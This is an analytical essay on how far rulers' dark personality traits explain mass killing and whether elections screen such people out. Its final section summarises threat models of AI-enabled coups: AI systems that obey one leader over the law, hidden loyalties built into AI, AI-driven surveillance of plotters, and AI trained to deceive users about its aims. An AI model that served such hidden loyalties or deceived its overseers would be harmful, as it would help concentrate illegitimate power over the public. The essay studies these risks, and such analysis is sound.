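The closest comparison for atrocities is between successive rulers of the same system. Within weeks of Stalin's death in March 1953, his successors had released many prisoners and dropped a fabricated case against a group of mostly Jewish doctors. Terror on Stalin's scale never returned. The party, the police and the official doctrine were still the same, and slow trends such as rising education can't explain such a sudden change.

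But the successors were not necessarily kinder men. Lavrentiy Beria, who had run Stalin's secret police and organised mass deportations, pushed to release prisoners and helped end the doctors' case. Khrushchev had helped carry out the purges in Moscow and Ukraine. Once in power, he sent troops to crush the Hungarian uprising of 1956, and soldiers shot striking workers in Novocherkassk in 1962.

Fear may explain the early reforms better than kindness does. Each of these men had known for years that Stalin could have him shot, and none of them wanted a colleague to have the same power. If so, Stalin's death saved lives mainly by ending one man's dominance, and almost any successor surrounded by nervous equals would have killed fewer people.

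Stalin's record also complicates the argument. The mass executions that began in 1937 ended in late 1938, while he was still firmly in charge. A lasting trait can't by itself explain why killing rose and fell so sharply within two years. But the killing stopped when the leadership ordered it to, which is good evidence that it depended on Stalin.

Mao died in September 1976, and within a month his colleagues had arrested his widow and other leading radicals. Deng Xiaoping came to power in 1978. In Jones and Olken's data, China's economy grew by an average of 1.7% a year under Mao and 5.9% a year afterwards. Political killing on the scale of the Cultural Revolution did not return, although the army killed protesters in Beijing in 1989.

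The doctrine changed along with the leader, as Deng's party gave up class struggle as its main task and turned to economic growth. We therefore can't use this succession to separate the effects of Mao's character from those of his beliefs. Deng's own experience may have mattered too, since he had lost his posts twice in Mao's last ten years. But he had not always been mild, and had helped run the campaign against "rightists" in 1957. The worst violence of the Cultural Revolution had also passed several years before Mao died.

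Both comparisons can mislead because each starts with one of the most murderous rulers in history, and almost anyone who follows such a ruler will look mild. This would be true even if killing depended entirely on circumstances, because the years after an exceptionally bad period are usually less bad. A fair test would also include successions after ordinary autocrats, some of whom were followed by someone worse.

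Some successions changed little. In North Korea, power passed from Kim Il-sung to his son in 1994 and to his grandson in 2011, and the political prison camps stayed open. Perhaps the institutions matter more there than the ruler, or perhaps the three rulers made similar choices. Jones and Olken's method could not distinguish these explanations, because it detects a leader's influence only when the next leader is different.

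### Mass killing and unchecked power

The political scientist R. J. Rummel argued that governments with fewer limits on their power kill more people. In the 1990s he compiled estimates of what he called democide, the murder of people by governments. According to WorldAtlas' *The Deadliest Dictator Regimes In History*, the term includes deaths from forced labour, in concentration camps and in famines that a state engineered. Most modern historians treat his totals as upper bounds.

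A more recent count, in *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, which Althaus co-wrote, gives a similar result. It covers events since 1800 that each killed more than 500,000 people through mass violence, and attributes 60% of the deaths to totalitarian regimes, 30% to other authoritarian regimes and less than 3% to democracies. Althaus and his co-authors stress that they are not historians and are unsure about many of the classifications.

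These figures are totals, not rates, so they don't account for how many people lived under each kind of regime or for how long. Democracies were rare for much of the period, which helps keep their total low, and Mao's China was so populous that even a modest rate of killing would have caused an enormous number of deaths. Still, the gap between 90% and 3% is too large for population alone to explain.

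We can't tell from such figures whether unchecked power or bad character caused the harm, because the two often occur together. Studies of personalist rule can't easily settle the question either. Geddes and colleagues count killing fellow officers as one sign of such rule, so part of its link with violence comes from how they measure personalist rule.

Unchecked power and character may also multiply each other's effects. Suppose, using invented numbers, that these were the chances of a ruler starting a mass killing while in office.

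| | Strong limits on power | No limits on power |
|---|---|---|
| Ruler without high dark traits | 0.5% | 10% |
| Ruler with high dark traits | 2% | 40% |

In the table, dark traits make a mass killing four times as likely with or without strong limits, and a lack of limits makes it twenty times as likely with or without dark traits. For a ruler with dark traits and no strong limits, the risk is 40%. Without the dark traits, it would fall by 30 percentage points, and with strong limits it would fall by 38. These reductions add up to 68 points, more than the whole risk, so his cruelty can't be divided into a percentage due to character and a percentage due to the regime. One can still ask how much less harm there would be if one of them were different.

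The table also suggests that strong limits on a leader's power can leave almost no visible effect from a trait that would matter enormously without them. That would help explain why a cruel person might do little damage in a democracy, and why Jones and Olken found large differences between autocrats but none between democratic leaders.

### Counting the ten worst atrocities

Ideological fanaticism is the strongest alternative to a leader's character as an explanation for a regime's cruelty. Althaus and his co-authors found that it was a major driver of eight of the ten worst atrocities since 1800, but this result depends on how they chose the ten and what they meant by a major driver.

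The essay ranks intentional mass killings by death toll. The ten worst killed 181 million people, 68% of the 266 million who died in all 116 events with more than 100,000 deaths. Eight of the ten fit the essay's explanation, including the Taiping Rebellion in nineteenth-century China, whose leader claimed to be a messiah. The two exceptions are the First World War, which the essay attributes mainly to competition between great powers, and Leopold II's Congo, which it attributes mainly to greed.

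Some of the choices could have gone the other way:

- The essay splits the Second World War into three entries.
- Adjusting for the size of the world's population would probably bring in the Napoleonic Wars and reduce the eight to seven.
- For three nineteenth-century atrocities, including the Taiping Rebellion, the totals include deaths from disease and starvation, because the records are too poor to separate them from direct killing.

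None of this would change the broad result that the Second World War, the Taiping Rebellion and the regimes of Mao and Stalin make up most of the deaths.

The rule about intention matters more. It includes the Soviet famine in Ukraine, because there is evidence that Stalin deliberately made it worse, but excludes about 30 million deaths in Mao's Great Leap Forward and 25 to 30 million in famines in British India. Some people kill deliberately for land or money, as Leopold's agents did, so counting only deliberate killing won't necessarily fill the list with ideologues.

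Leaving out the Great Leap Forward is a serious loss for the argument about character, though. The dark factor includes disregard for harm as well as a wish to cause it, and a ruler who continues a disastrous policy while people starve may show that disregard even if he never wanted anyone to die. Counting only intentional deaths excludes the cases where callousness without cruelty might have done the most damage.

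The essay's test for a major driver is also fairly loose. Fanaticism passes if the authors judge, overall, that it was among the handful of most important causes. Several causes can pass such a test at once, and the essay lists leaders' personalities among the other causes, along with instability, inequality and historical grievances. The essay counts fanaticism as a major driver of eight of the ten events, but that doesn't mean leaders' character was a major driver of only the other two. A malevolent leader might pass the same test for most of the ten.

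Some independent evidence supports the importance of beliefs. *Isolating the Roles of Religion Ethnicity and Political Ideology in Mass Atrocities* (Eswaran, 2021) used data from 1800 to 2020 and found that all three were associated with mass atrocities, with religion a stronger influence than ethnicity. But because the study examined what divides people into "us" and "them", it can't show how much depended on who was in charge.

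### Violent doctrines and the people who lead them

According to the fanaticism essay, Hitler, Lenin, Stalin and Mao were probably all fanatics years before they took power. Hitler set out his racial theories and called for violence in *Mein Kampf* in 1925, eight years before he became chancellor. Lenin wrote in 1906 of a "desperate, bloody war of extermination". Their later power can't have given them these beliefs. The essay argues that fanatics build totalitarian states because they can't accept equal rights for people they consider irredeemably evil.

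This timing doesn't favour doctrine over character as an explanation, since dark traits would also have been present early. The essay accepts Althaus and Baumann's point that such traits draw people to violent doctrines, and adds that the leaders of fanatical movements almost always have them. It suggests that narcissism may also lead people to invent doctrines or rework old ones. Stalin and Mao gave their names to their own versions of communism, and Kim Il-sung developed an official ideology for North Korea. A callous leader can make a violent doctrine harsher, and the doctrine gives him followers who would never have killed for him alone.

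If all this is right, controlling for ideology would hide part of the effect of character. Suppose a sadist turns a harsh movement into a murderous one. A researcher who compares him only with leaders of equally murderous movements will conclude that his sadism made little difference, even though it helped make the movement murderous. A researcher who ignores ideology makes the opposite mistake and blames the leader for popular hatreds that predate him.

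The cases that help separate the effects of character and ideology are those where a leader with dark traits had no elaborate doctrine, or a fanatical movement had a leader without such traits. Idi Amin and Francisco Macías Nguema come close to the first kind. Both were extremely brutal but had nothing like the developed ideology of Hitler or Mao, and neither was responsible for one of the ten worst atrocities. This may be because a cruel leader needs a doctrine to kill millions, or only because Uganda and Equatorial Guinea were much smaller and weaker than Germany or China.

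Fanatical movements whose leaders clearly lacked dark traits are harder to find, partly because the same behaviour can be evidence of either fanaticism or dark traits. A man who announces that he is the messiah may be a sincere believer, a narcissist or both. The essay reasonably calls the line between a leader's personality and his ideology "blurry", but this means that raters may be counting the same behaviour twice, once as ideology and once as personality.

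### Indonesia in 1965–66

Another objection is that people who think of themselves as reasonable and liberal can also support mass killing. In 1965–66, the Indonesian army and allied militias killed between 500,000 and a million people, mostly communists or people they accused of being communists. The United States and other Western powers encouraged the purge and provided intelligence.

We can explain the American part in this without dark traits or unchecked rule at home. The officials served an elected president, and they didn't have to watch anyone die. Someone with an ordinary personality could have approved the policy because they were confident that stopping communism justified the deaths. Critics of the emphasis on fanaticism conclude that both respectable and extreme doctrines can be dangerous.

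Defenders of liberal democracy reply that this anti-communism was itself fanatical, because it divided the world into good and evil and justified almost any method. They add that American officials had to hide what they did because it violated their country's principles, and that released documents later allowed people to condemn it openly. The critics can answer that many communists likewise say Stalin betrayed communism. The defenders' reply also risks being circular, because if any belief counts as fanatical once people kill for it, fanaticism is behind every ideological massacre by definition.

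The reply about secrecy is the stronger one because it identifies an institutional difference that doesn't depend on labels. But those institutions protected Americans much better than they protected Indonesians. The contrast between Leopold II's Belgium and his Congo was similar. This pattern can be hidden in counts of deaths by regime, because if deaths are assigned to the government whose forces did the killing, a democracy's total leaves out massacres it only encouraged.

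### How much can one attribute to character?

The evidence supports a large role for individual rulers in autocracies. Natural deaths and failed assassinations show that rulers affect growth and institutions, and the Soviet succession makes it likely that they also affect how much a regime kills. Whether the rulers' dark traits were responsible is mostly a matter of judgement. Biographies make this plausible for men such as Stalin, but killing could also have fallen under Khrushchev because frightened colleagues refused to let anyone become another Stalin.

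Even if character strongly affects each ruler's risk of committing mass killing, it may not account for most mass killings. Under the invented risks for rulers without limits, removing dark traits would prevent only about a fifth of mass killings if 9% of those rulers were high in them, and nearly half if 29% were.

A few mass killings account for most of the victims. If rulers with dark traits tend to kill more people once they start, they could be responsible for most of the deaths while starting only a minority of mass killings. That is one reason to worry about such rulers even if they are rare, but it also means that any estimate of their share of the deaths depends heavily on how one explains the behaviour of three or four men.

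A better study would apply Jones and Olken's method to data on the killing of civilians, and would rate leaders' characters based only on their lives before office. There might never be enough cases for this. Jones and Olken had 29 autocrats whose deaths they could use to study economic growth, and most autocrats aren't carrying out a mass killing when they die.

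## How far do elections keep such people out of power?

Elections probably do little to stop people with dark traits from winning office. They do more to remove such people from office, though sometimes late and not always permanently.

Anyone who wants to govern a democracy has to stand for office, win a party's backing, win enough votes and then keep the job. Each step could screen out people with malevolent traits. An advantage at one step can cancel out a handicap at another, so a study of voters alone can't show how well a democracy keeps such people out of power.

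### Who stands

The best evidence on ordinary candidates comes from Germany. Maier, Dian and Oschatz (2022), in *Who Are the "Dark" Politicians?*, contacted 3,842 candidates in six state elections and asked how far they agreed with six statements, such as "I want my rivals to fail". The 1,632 usable responses averaged 2.50 on a scale from 1 to 5, which Maier and colleagues call moderate.

They also conclude that politicians are clearly darker than ordinary citizens, because German students in another study scored 0.5 to 0.7 points lower. The comparison is too weak to support that, because the students filled in different questionnaires. The candidates' statements had to be mild enough that politicians wouldn't abandon the survey. One was "There are things you should hide from other people to preserve your reputation", which plenty of kind people would agree with. Milder statements get more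 agreement, which raises the average even if the candidates are no darker than the students.

A 2019 study by Schumacher and Zettler, cited in *The peculiar personality of strongmen*, found that Danish politicians scored higher than voters on honesty-humility, a trait that covers sincerity, fairness and modesty. People low in this trait tend to have dark traits, and among the German candidates the correlation between honesty-humility and the dark score was −0.42.

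Both studies rely on politicians' descriptions of themselves, and a good liar will answer questions about honesty the same way an honest person does. Schumacher and Zettler thought that politicians flattered themselves no more than citizens do. Maier and colleagues add that some politicians may think the job requires some ruthlessness and see no reason to hide it. It is plausible that they would admit to wanting their rivals to fail, but less plausible that they would admit to anything worse. More than half of the German candidates did not take part, and the most manipulative ones had good reason not to.

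Experts rate famous politicians as much darker than the German candidates rated themselves. Maier and colleagues cite a study in which experts gave 49 leading candidates in 22 countries an average rating of 2.6. They describe the German candidates as somewhat less dark, but this understates the gap because the experts' scale ran from 0 to 4. On the German scale, 2.6 becomes 3.6, more than a point above the German candidates' average. Leading politicians may be darker than people who run for a state parliament, or the experts may have rated too harshly and the candidates rated themselves too favorably.

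Candidates for a state parliament are also a poor guide to people who want to run a country. About 38% of the German sample stood for small parties without seats, most of whom had little chance of winning, and someone who mainly wanted power would be unlikely to run for such a party. These studies found no sign that large numbers of people with dark personalities run for office, but they are weak evidence about the few people who seek the highest offices.

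German voters also could not have spotted the darker candidates from their public profiles. Age, sex, ideology, extremism, incumbency and electoral success together explained only about 5% of the variation in candidates' dark-trait scores. Younger, more right-wing and more extreme candidates scored only slightly higher. The predicted difference between the far left and the far right was about half a point.

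### Whom parties nominate

Parties ought to be better judges of character than voters because party members often work with a candidate for years. There is little direct evidence on whether they use this knowledge, and it isn't encouraging. Smith and colleagues describe a 2013 study of 231 local politicians in Britain by Silvester, Wyatt and Randall. The more Machiavellian politicians admitted to more political manoeuvring, but other people didn't rate them significantly worse. Perhaps their colleagues didn't notice the manoeuvring, or liked having someone on their side who did it.

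The German survey provides indirect evidence. In most German states, seats depend heavily on how parties rank their candidates, so who wins depends partly on the parties. Winners scored 0.13 points lower on dark traits than losers of similar age, sex and ideology, which is less than a fifth of a standard deviation. The difference vanished when Maier and colleagues adjusted for other personality traits, but these included honesty-humility, which is so close to the opposite of a dark personality that adjusting for it removes part of what the comparison is meant to measure. At most, German parties and voters together prefer slightly less dark candidates, and the difference between winners and losers could instead be due to differences between large and small parties.

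A party can't do much about a leader who controls it. Andrej Babiš, for example, founded the party he led when he became Czech prime minister, and Recep Tayyip Erdoğan helped to found his. Primaries also weaken a party's ability to screen candidates. Since the 1970s, ordinary voters rather than party officials have chosen most of the delegates who nominate American presidential candidates, so an outsider can win the nomination against the wishes of colleagues who know them well.

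In parliamentary systems, politicians who need one another's votes can also reject a leader whose party has won an election. Geert Wilders's party came first in the Dutch election of 2023, but its prospective partners would not accept him as prime minister, and he gave up his claim so that a coalition could form. Their refusal is not evidence about his character.

### Whom voters choose

Some evidence suggests that voters reward psychopathy. In *The Electoral Success of Angels and Demons*, Nai (2019) compared expert ratings of 122 candidates with their results in 55 national elections. Candidates rated as more psychopathic did better, as did those rated as more conscientious or more open to new experience. According to Smith and colleagues, each extra point of psychopathy went with a 6% larger vote share. Narcissism helped some right-wing candidates, and Machiavellianism made no clear difference.

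The experts in this survey rated the candidates after the election, when they usually knew who had won. They may have noticed toughness more in winners than in losers, which would link higher psychopathy ratings to winning even if voters didn't care about psychopathy. Nai controlled for several other factors, but this wouldn't remove the problem. The German candidates also rated themselves after their elections, so knowing the result may have affected their answers too, but those answers show no advantage for candidates with darker traits.

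Most voters seem to dislike dark traits when researchers ask them directly. *The dark side of the mood* (2023) combined a survey after the 2020 American presidential election with an experiment. In the survey of 1,064 voters, those who saw more dark traits in Joe Biden or Donald Trump liked him less, even after adjusting for party loyalty. People may also see bad traits in someone because they already dislike him, so the experiment controlled what participants read. The paper reports that a negative description of a candidate's personality made people like the candidate less.

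One reason dark candidates can do well is that they don't have to please most people. Nai, Ferreira da Silva and colleagues (2025) note in *Ripping the public apart?* that the public at large tends to dislike dark politicians, while more aggressive voters rather like them. If four candidates compete and the one with the most votes wins, a candidate with the support of 35% of voters can win even if the rest are appalled. The same candidate would probably lose a runoff against a single opponent.

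Smith and colleagues also report strong links between candidates' dark traits and campaigning with personal attacks or appeals to fear. Fear may in turn change what voters want. The psychologist Leanne ten Brinke says in UBC Magazine's *The "strongmen" who are breaking democracies* that people facing war or economic uncertainty are more likely to support a dominant leader. Some voters may see cunning that the country needs where others see deceit.

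Voters who choose such leaders need not be cruel themselves. A study covered by PsyPost found that people's views on hierarchy and authority predicted their vote better than their own narcissism or sadism did.

### Seeing it only in the other side

Party loyalty weakens whatever protection voters provide, as the gap between strong Democrats' and strong Republicans' ratings of Trump's Machiavellianism suggests.

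But partisans do not always miss these traits in their own candidate. Smith and colleagues describe a study in which Hyatt and colleagues asked 120 Clinton voters and 118 Trump voters to rate Trump's personality after the 2016 election. Both groups rated him high in narcissism and psychopathy, but they disagreed about what those traits would do. Clinton's voters thought his personality had helped him in the campaign but would hurt him in office, with average scores of 4.28 and 2.86. Trump's voters saw a much smaller drop, from 4.98 to 4.53. These are only voters' opinions, but they suggest partisans can notice a trait and still consider it an asset.

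Smith and colleagues also report that Prusik (2025) found something similar among 456 American voters. Republicans who saw Trump as narcissistic tended to support him more, while Democrats who saw him that way tended to support him less. In general, dark traits hurt a candidate more among voters who already opposed that candidate.

That leaves fairly few people whose votes might change. Suppose that 45% of voters always back one party, 45% always back the other, and the remaining 10% normally split evenly. If one party nominates a plainly malevolent candidate and the uncommitted voters turn against him by 70 to 30, he still gets 48% of the vote. A mild recession under the other party could easily give him the few extra points he needs to win.

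Warning voters also becomes hard. If each side calls the other's candidate a psychopath at every election, voters can't tell a correct warning from the usual abuse. The people best placed to give a credible warning are on the candidate's own side, and they have the most to lose by giving it.

Party loyalty has limits, though. In surveys between 2018 and 2020, strong Republicans who saw Trump as more psychopathic were less willing to vote, and this pattern strengthened over time. They may not have switched sides, but a candidate also loses votes when supporters stay at home.

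### What went with success among American presidents

Voters might have some reason to tolerate dark traits if they made leaders better. Two studies of American presidents suggest that some related traits do. Both use personality ratings that biographers and other experts gave to 42 presidents, from George Washington to George W. Bush.

Lilienfeld and colleagues (2012) separated two parts of psychopathy. Fearless dominance means boldness, social confidence and calm under pressure, while impulsive antisociality means recklessness and disregard for rules. According to Smith and colleagues, presidents high in fearless dominance were rated better on overall performance, persuading the public and handling crises. Impulsive antisociality had almost no benefits and was associated with bad character and with attempts in Congress to impeach the president.

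Watts and colleagues (2013) found more mixed results for grandiose narcissism, the showy, self-admiring kind. It was associated with winning the popular vote, skill at setting the agenda and being judged great by historians, but also with unethical conduct and a higher chance of facing impeachment. Vulnerable narcissism, the touchier and more insecure kind, was associated with unethical conduct and political self-interest.

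Many people are bold without being callous, and D, the proposed core of the dark traits, mostly leaves out such boldness, so this study doesn't show that a bit of psychopathy makes a good president. Hindsight may also bias the ratings, since a biographer who admires how a president handled a war may remember him as fearless for that reason. The link between impulsive antisociality and bad character is by far the strongest of those Smith and colleagues quote from this study, but the two terms describe nearly the same thing.

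The studies help explain why voters choose badly. Boldness is easy to see in a campaign, but only some bold people are also callous, so voters who pick the most fearless candidate in a crisis could get a callous leader or one who isn't.

Harden (2021) studied the 19 presidents who held office from 1897 to 2009 and found that those with higher narcissism ratings were more likely to start disputes with other countries without the help of allies. Theodore Roosevelt, Lyndon Johnson and Richard Nixon had the highest ratings. They governed for about 18 of the 112 years but started about half of the disputes. Three presidents are too few to prove much, and Johnson and Nixon both governed during the Vietnam War, which may explain some of their disputes. Still, presidents can often use force abroad without waiting for Congress, so their character probably matters more there than in domestic policy.

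### After a bad choice: 14 strongmen

Voting out a bad leader is a democracy's last defence, but voters don't always do it. In Dolan (2025), *Dark personalities more prevalent in less democratic countries, massive study shows*, Craig Neumann, a psychologist at the University of North Texas, describes earlier work on American senators. In that work, senators with benevolent traits co-sponsored more bills, but those with malevolent traits stayed in office longer. Safe seats may explain some of this, since senators who hold them have less need to be agreeable.

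In 2020, Nai and Toros compared 14 elected strongmen with other candidates. These 14 offer a rougher test of whether elections keep such people out of power, but one with higher stakes. The table covers them to the end of 2025, so it does not include Hungary's election of April 2026.

| Leader | How he lost national office | At the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Babiš (Czech Republic) | Lost the 2021 election | Prime minister again |
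| Bolsonaro (Brazil) | Lost the 2022 election | In prison for plotting a coup |
| Duterte (Philippines) | Reached his term limit in 2022 | In custody in The Hague |
| Erdoğan (Turkey) | Did not lose it | President |
| Gruevski (Macedonia) | Resigned in 2016 after a wiretapping scandal | Out of office, having fled to Hungary |
| Modi (India) | Did not lose it | Prime minister |
| Netanyahu (Israel) | Opponents formed a coalition in 2021 | Prime minister again |
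| Orbán (Hungary) | Did not lose it after returning in 2010 | Prime minister |
| Putin (Russia) | Did not lose it | President |
| Salvini (Italy) | His coalition collapsed in 2019 | Deputy prime minister again |
| Sargsyan (Armenia) | Resigned after mass protests in 2018 | Out of office |
| Strache (Austria) | Resigned over a secretly filmed video in 2019 | Out of office |
| Trump (United States) | Lost the 2020 election | President again |
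| Vučić (Serbia) | Did not lose it | President |

Nine of the 14 lost office at least once, none of them through assassination or a coup. Elections, term limits, scandals and coalition partners forced most of them out, whereas insiders deposed about two thirds of the fallen autocrats in Svolik's count.

But four of the nine came back. Voters often throw out a government because of prices or a pandemic, and they can bring it back when its successor disappoints them, so losing an election is not a lasting judgement on a leader's character. Courts and legislatures sometimes ban a leader for longer. After Bolsonaro's defeat, Brazil's electoral court barred him from running until 2030. The US Senate voted 57 to 43 to convict Trump in February 2021, short of the two thirds it needed, so he remained free to stand.

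The leaders who didn't lose office stayed for different reasons. In India, Modi's party lost its majority in 2024 but remained the largest in parliament, so he had to govern with partners. In Russia, the authorities kept Putin's best-known opponent, Alexei Navalny, off the ballot in 2018, and constitutional amendments in 2020 allowed Putin to run twice more. Turkey still holds contested elections, but in March 2025 the authorities jailed the mayor of Istanbul, Erdoğan's strongest likely challenger. A leader may stay because enough people still want him or because he has made it harder to vote him out. Often both are true, and long popularity gives him time to change the rules.

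Nai and Toros chose these men because they had already gained national power, so their fates can't show how many similar politicians the earlier filters stopped. There is also no matched group of ordinary leaders to show whether nine departures in 14 is a lot. Someone should compare them with the other winners in the same survey.

### Hitler's 52 days

Hitler became chancellor without ever winning a majority in a free election. His party won 2.6% of the vote in 1928, 18.3% in 1930, 37.3% in July 1932 and 33.1% in November 1932. In the presidential runoff in the spring of 1932, he lost to Paul von Hindenburg by 53.0% to 36.8%.

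Millions of votes had made Hitler impossible to ignore, but conservative politicians helped put him in office. Franz von Papen, a former chancellor, helped persuade President Hindenburg to make Hitler chancellor, which he did on 30 January 1933. Only two other Nazis joined the first cabinet, and Papen and his allies thought they could control him. They had met Hitler and bargained with him, so they should have been better judges of him than the public. But they wanted the support of his voters, and they badly misjudged what he could do as chancellor.

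The chance to correct the mistake disappeared within weeks. After a fire in the parliament building on 27 February, Hindenburg signed a decree that suspended basic liberties. The Nazis and their police allies terrorised opponents before the election of 5 March, but the party still won only 43.9% of the vote. On 23 March, 52 days after Hitler's appointment, parliament gave his cabinet the power to make laws without it. The Communist deputies were under arrest or in hiding, and only the Social Democrats voted against. By mid-July, the Nazi Party was the only legal party.

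Germany's constitution made this easier. It let the president appoint a chancellor without a majority and govern by emergency decree, and earlier chancellors had got used to ruling that way. When a country's safeguards are already weak, its people have much less time to discover that they have chosen a bad leader.

### Six hours in Seoul

South Korea reacted much faster when its president overreached. On the night of 3 December 2024, Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Lawmakers climbed fences to get in, and at about one in the morning all 190 present voted to end martial law. Yoon agreed to lift it about six hours after his announcement.

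Removing him took longer. The first attempt to impeach him failed on 7 December when nearly all of his party's members boycotted the vote. A week later, the Assembly impeached him by 204 votes to 85, just above the 200 it needed. The opposition had 192 seats, so at least 12 members of Yoon's party must have voted to impeach him. The Constitutional Court removed him unanimously on 4 April 2025, and voters elected his successor in June.

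This was a test of institutions rather than evidence about Yoon's character, and it shows how much institutions depend on people. In its ruling, the court credited citizens who resisted and soldiers and police who carried out their orders half-heartedly. An elected leader with obedient AI in place of those soldiers would face no such reluctance. Five fewer votes in December would have kept Yoon in office for the time being, and that margin came from politicians willing to vote against their own side.

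### Do democracies have kinder citizens?

Two large studies from 2025 found that people in better-run countries report fewer dark traits. This could suggest, though it doesn't prove, that democracies start with better people to choose from.

Neumann, Kaufman and ten Brinke used answers from 247,981 people in 75 countries who visited a website offering personality tests. As Dolan reports, people in full democracies scored lower on dark traits and higher on kindness and trust than people in autocracies. The pattern held when the researchers adjusted for age, education and income, and when they left out countries with very large samples.

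Zettler and colleagues compared the D scores of a still larger sample, 1.8 million people from 183 countries, with corruption, inequality, poverty and violence about 20 years earlier. Scores tended to be higher in countries and American states where these conditions had been worse. The University of Copenhagen names Indonesia and Mexico among the higher-scoring countries and Denmark and New Zealand among the lower-scoring ones. The university calls the relation moderate in its summary, *"Dark" personality thrives in societies with corruption and inequality*, while BBC Science Focus calls it small in *These are the countries with the darkest personalities, according to science*.

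Both studies relied on people who chose to take an online test, and the people who do that in Denmark may differ from those who do it in Indonesia. Cultures also differ in how readily people pick extreme answers. When most people score in the lower half of the scale, careless or cautious answers near the middle raise a country's average, making its people seem to have darker personalities than they do.

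The studies can't establish cause and effect either. Measuring conditions 20 years earlier makes it less likely that today's citizens caused them, but countries that were corrupt then tend to have been corrupt for a long time. Neumann argues that citizens' characters help determine whether a democracy survives. His data fit that idea, but they would look much the same if living under a dictator taught people to distrust and deceive.

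Even if the differences are real, they are weak evidence about leaders, because a ruler isn't an average citizen. Suppose that scores follow a bell curve and that the average in autocracies is 0.2 standard deviations higher, a figure chosen only for illustration. The share of people more than two standard deviations above the democratic average would rise from 2.3% to 3.6%. If such people were five times as likely as others to reach the top in both kinds of country, they would make up about 10% of leaders in democracies and 16% in autocracies. Making them about eight times as likely in autocracies would produce the same gap even if the two populations were identical. How a country picks its leaders could therefore easily matter more than what its citizens are like.

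### Choosing better leaders or replacing bad ones

The philosopher Karl Popper argued in 1945 that political thinkers should ask how to arrange institutions so that bad rulers can't do too much damage, instead of who should rule. He valued democracy mainly because it lets people remove a government without bloodshed. The evidence on dark traits mostly supports him. Judging by candidates' self-ratings, voters have at best a slight preference for decent people. Experts rate many successful democratic politicians as highly narcissistic, and party loyalty keeps voters from agreeing on who is dangerous.

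Elections may still improve selection even if voters are poor judges, because they change what it takes to win. Someone whose main skill is having rivals killed has no great advantage in a contest won by giving speeches and building coalitions. This could keep the very worst people out without anyone recognising them. It's a reasonable guess, but nobody has collected enough comparable ratings of elected leaders and unelected rulers to test it.

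For now, the case for replacement is stronger. Voters removed three of the 14 strongmen, and a fourth left because his term ran out. Nobody had to prove that any of the four was malevolent. Democrats and Republicans may never agree on which candidate is a psychopath, but they can agree on how to count votes and when a term ends. A country that relies on these rules has to accept that they also remove good leaders.

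## What would advanced AI change about gaining and keeping power?

Rulers depend on soldiers, officials and workers, and fall if enough of these people refuse to cooperate. A ruler who controlled advanced AI would need the cooperation of fewer people.

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, a 2026 essay on the risks of AI, Amodei argues that the need for human helpers limits how repressive today's autocracies can be, because people are often unwilling to do the worst things a ruler wants. He runs the AI company Anthropic, so he knows the technology well but also has a commercial interest in people believing it will be powerful.

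Subordinates' refusal to carry out orders has been an unreliable limit on leaders. Stalin and Mao found enough people to carry out their purges, so replacing those people with AI would not have removed a restraint. AI would make the biggest difference where refusal still works, as it did in South Korea in 2024, when soldiers and police carried out a president's martial law orders half-heartedly.

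The fullest account of how AI could replace such people is Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (April 2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. It concerns AI that outperforms the best human experts at tasks such as weapons design and political strategy, which was far beyond any AI that existed at the time. No ruler has yet had AI that could replace most of his helpers, so claims about how it would affect the ways rulers lose office are forecasts, and each depends on conditions that may never hold.

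### How AI could weaken each way of losing office

A leader could use AI to win elections without cancelling or rigging any. Forethought describes a head of state who alone has AI with superhuman skill at strategy and persuasion, and uses it to plan campaigns and find weak points in the constitution. Cheap AI labour would also let his government enforce laws against opponents where it now lacks the staff to do so. Elections would still protect the public if the opposition had similarly good AI, so this danger depends on one side having a big lead. The AI would also have to change many votes, which is hard where most voters are loyal to a party.

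Courts rely on officials, police and, as a last resort, soldiers to enforce their rulings. If AI systems did that work and put the leader's orders first, he could ignore a ruling without asking anyone to break the law. Someone would first have to build systems that ranked him above the courts, and other branches of government would have to let him use them. In one of Forethought's scenarios, judges allow this under pressure from a popular president.

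Ministers and party officials can threaten a ruler because they run things he needs. A minister would have little to withhold if his department consisted of AI that answered to the ruler. Plotting would also be riskier. Amodei thinks powerful AI could read and make sense of all the world's electronic communications, and detect disloyalty before it spread.

A plotter who needs five colleagues, each 90% likely to keep his secret, already has only a 59% chance that nobody talks. If surveillance independently detects 30% of his approaches to them, the chance that the plot stays secret falls to

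(0.9 × 0.7)⁵ ≈ 10%

These figures are invented and based on the assumption that the surveillance serves the ruler. If the head of the security service controls it, the ruler has made it much easier for a rival to plot undetected.

AI could make coups harder for ordinary officers and easier for whoever controls autonomous weapons. If those weapons obeyed only the president, they would protect him from his generals, but he could also send them to close parliament. According to Forethought, more than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, and a few battalions have sometimes been enough when other forces could not intervene. A leader could therefore seize power this way before the army had replaced all its soldiers, if it had enough autonomous weapons and a command structure that let one person direct them.

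Mass protests work partly because strikes hurt the economy and soldiers may not want to shoot protesters. Neither would help much against a government whose factories and security forces ran without people. Forethought compares such a government to one funded by oil. If it can tax AI companies instead of citizens, it has less reason to keep citizens content. This forecast requires capable robots as well as software. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run, which mass production could cut to less than $1, but robots can't yet match people at every task.

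Stalin and Mao held power until they died. Stalin's successors could then end his terror because the secret police obeyed them. AI might let a ruler's policies outlast him, since Forethought suggests that coup leaders could deploy AI systems to pursue their goals far into the future. This would work only if the systems kept following his instructions after his death and nobody managed to change them.

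Foreign armies removed Idi Amin and Pol Pot from power, but a foreign army could do little against a country with much better AI than its own. Amodei compares such a war to one between humans and mice.

### Loyal workforces, hidden loyalties and exclusive access

Forethought identifies three developments that would make coups more likely. One is an AI workforce that is loyal to a single leader and puts his orders above the law and everyone else's instructions. This could happen because leaders have real authority and it is hard to write down in advance when a machine should disobey them, though there would also be pressure to make AI systems follow the law. Forethought imagines an army that buys robot soldiers in a hurry because a rival is rearming. Its engineers train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state, but nobody decides which takes priority when the two conflict.

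Advanced AI would make hidden loyalties harder to notice. An AI system could appear to serve an institution while furthering one person's interests, as a human spy does. Forethought thinks that executives at leading AI companies would be best placed to arrange this, particularly once AI did most of the development work and few employees could see what was happening. Researchers have already trained AI to deceive its users about its aims, though in 2025 Forethought judged this deception basic and easy to discover. It is unclear whether methods of hiding such loyalties will improve faster than methods of finding them.

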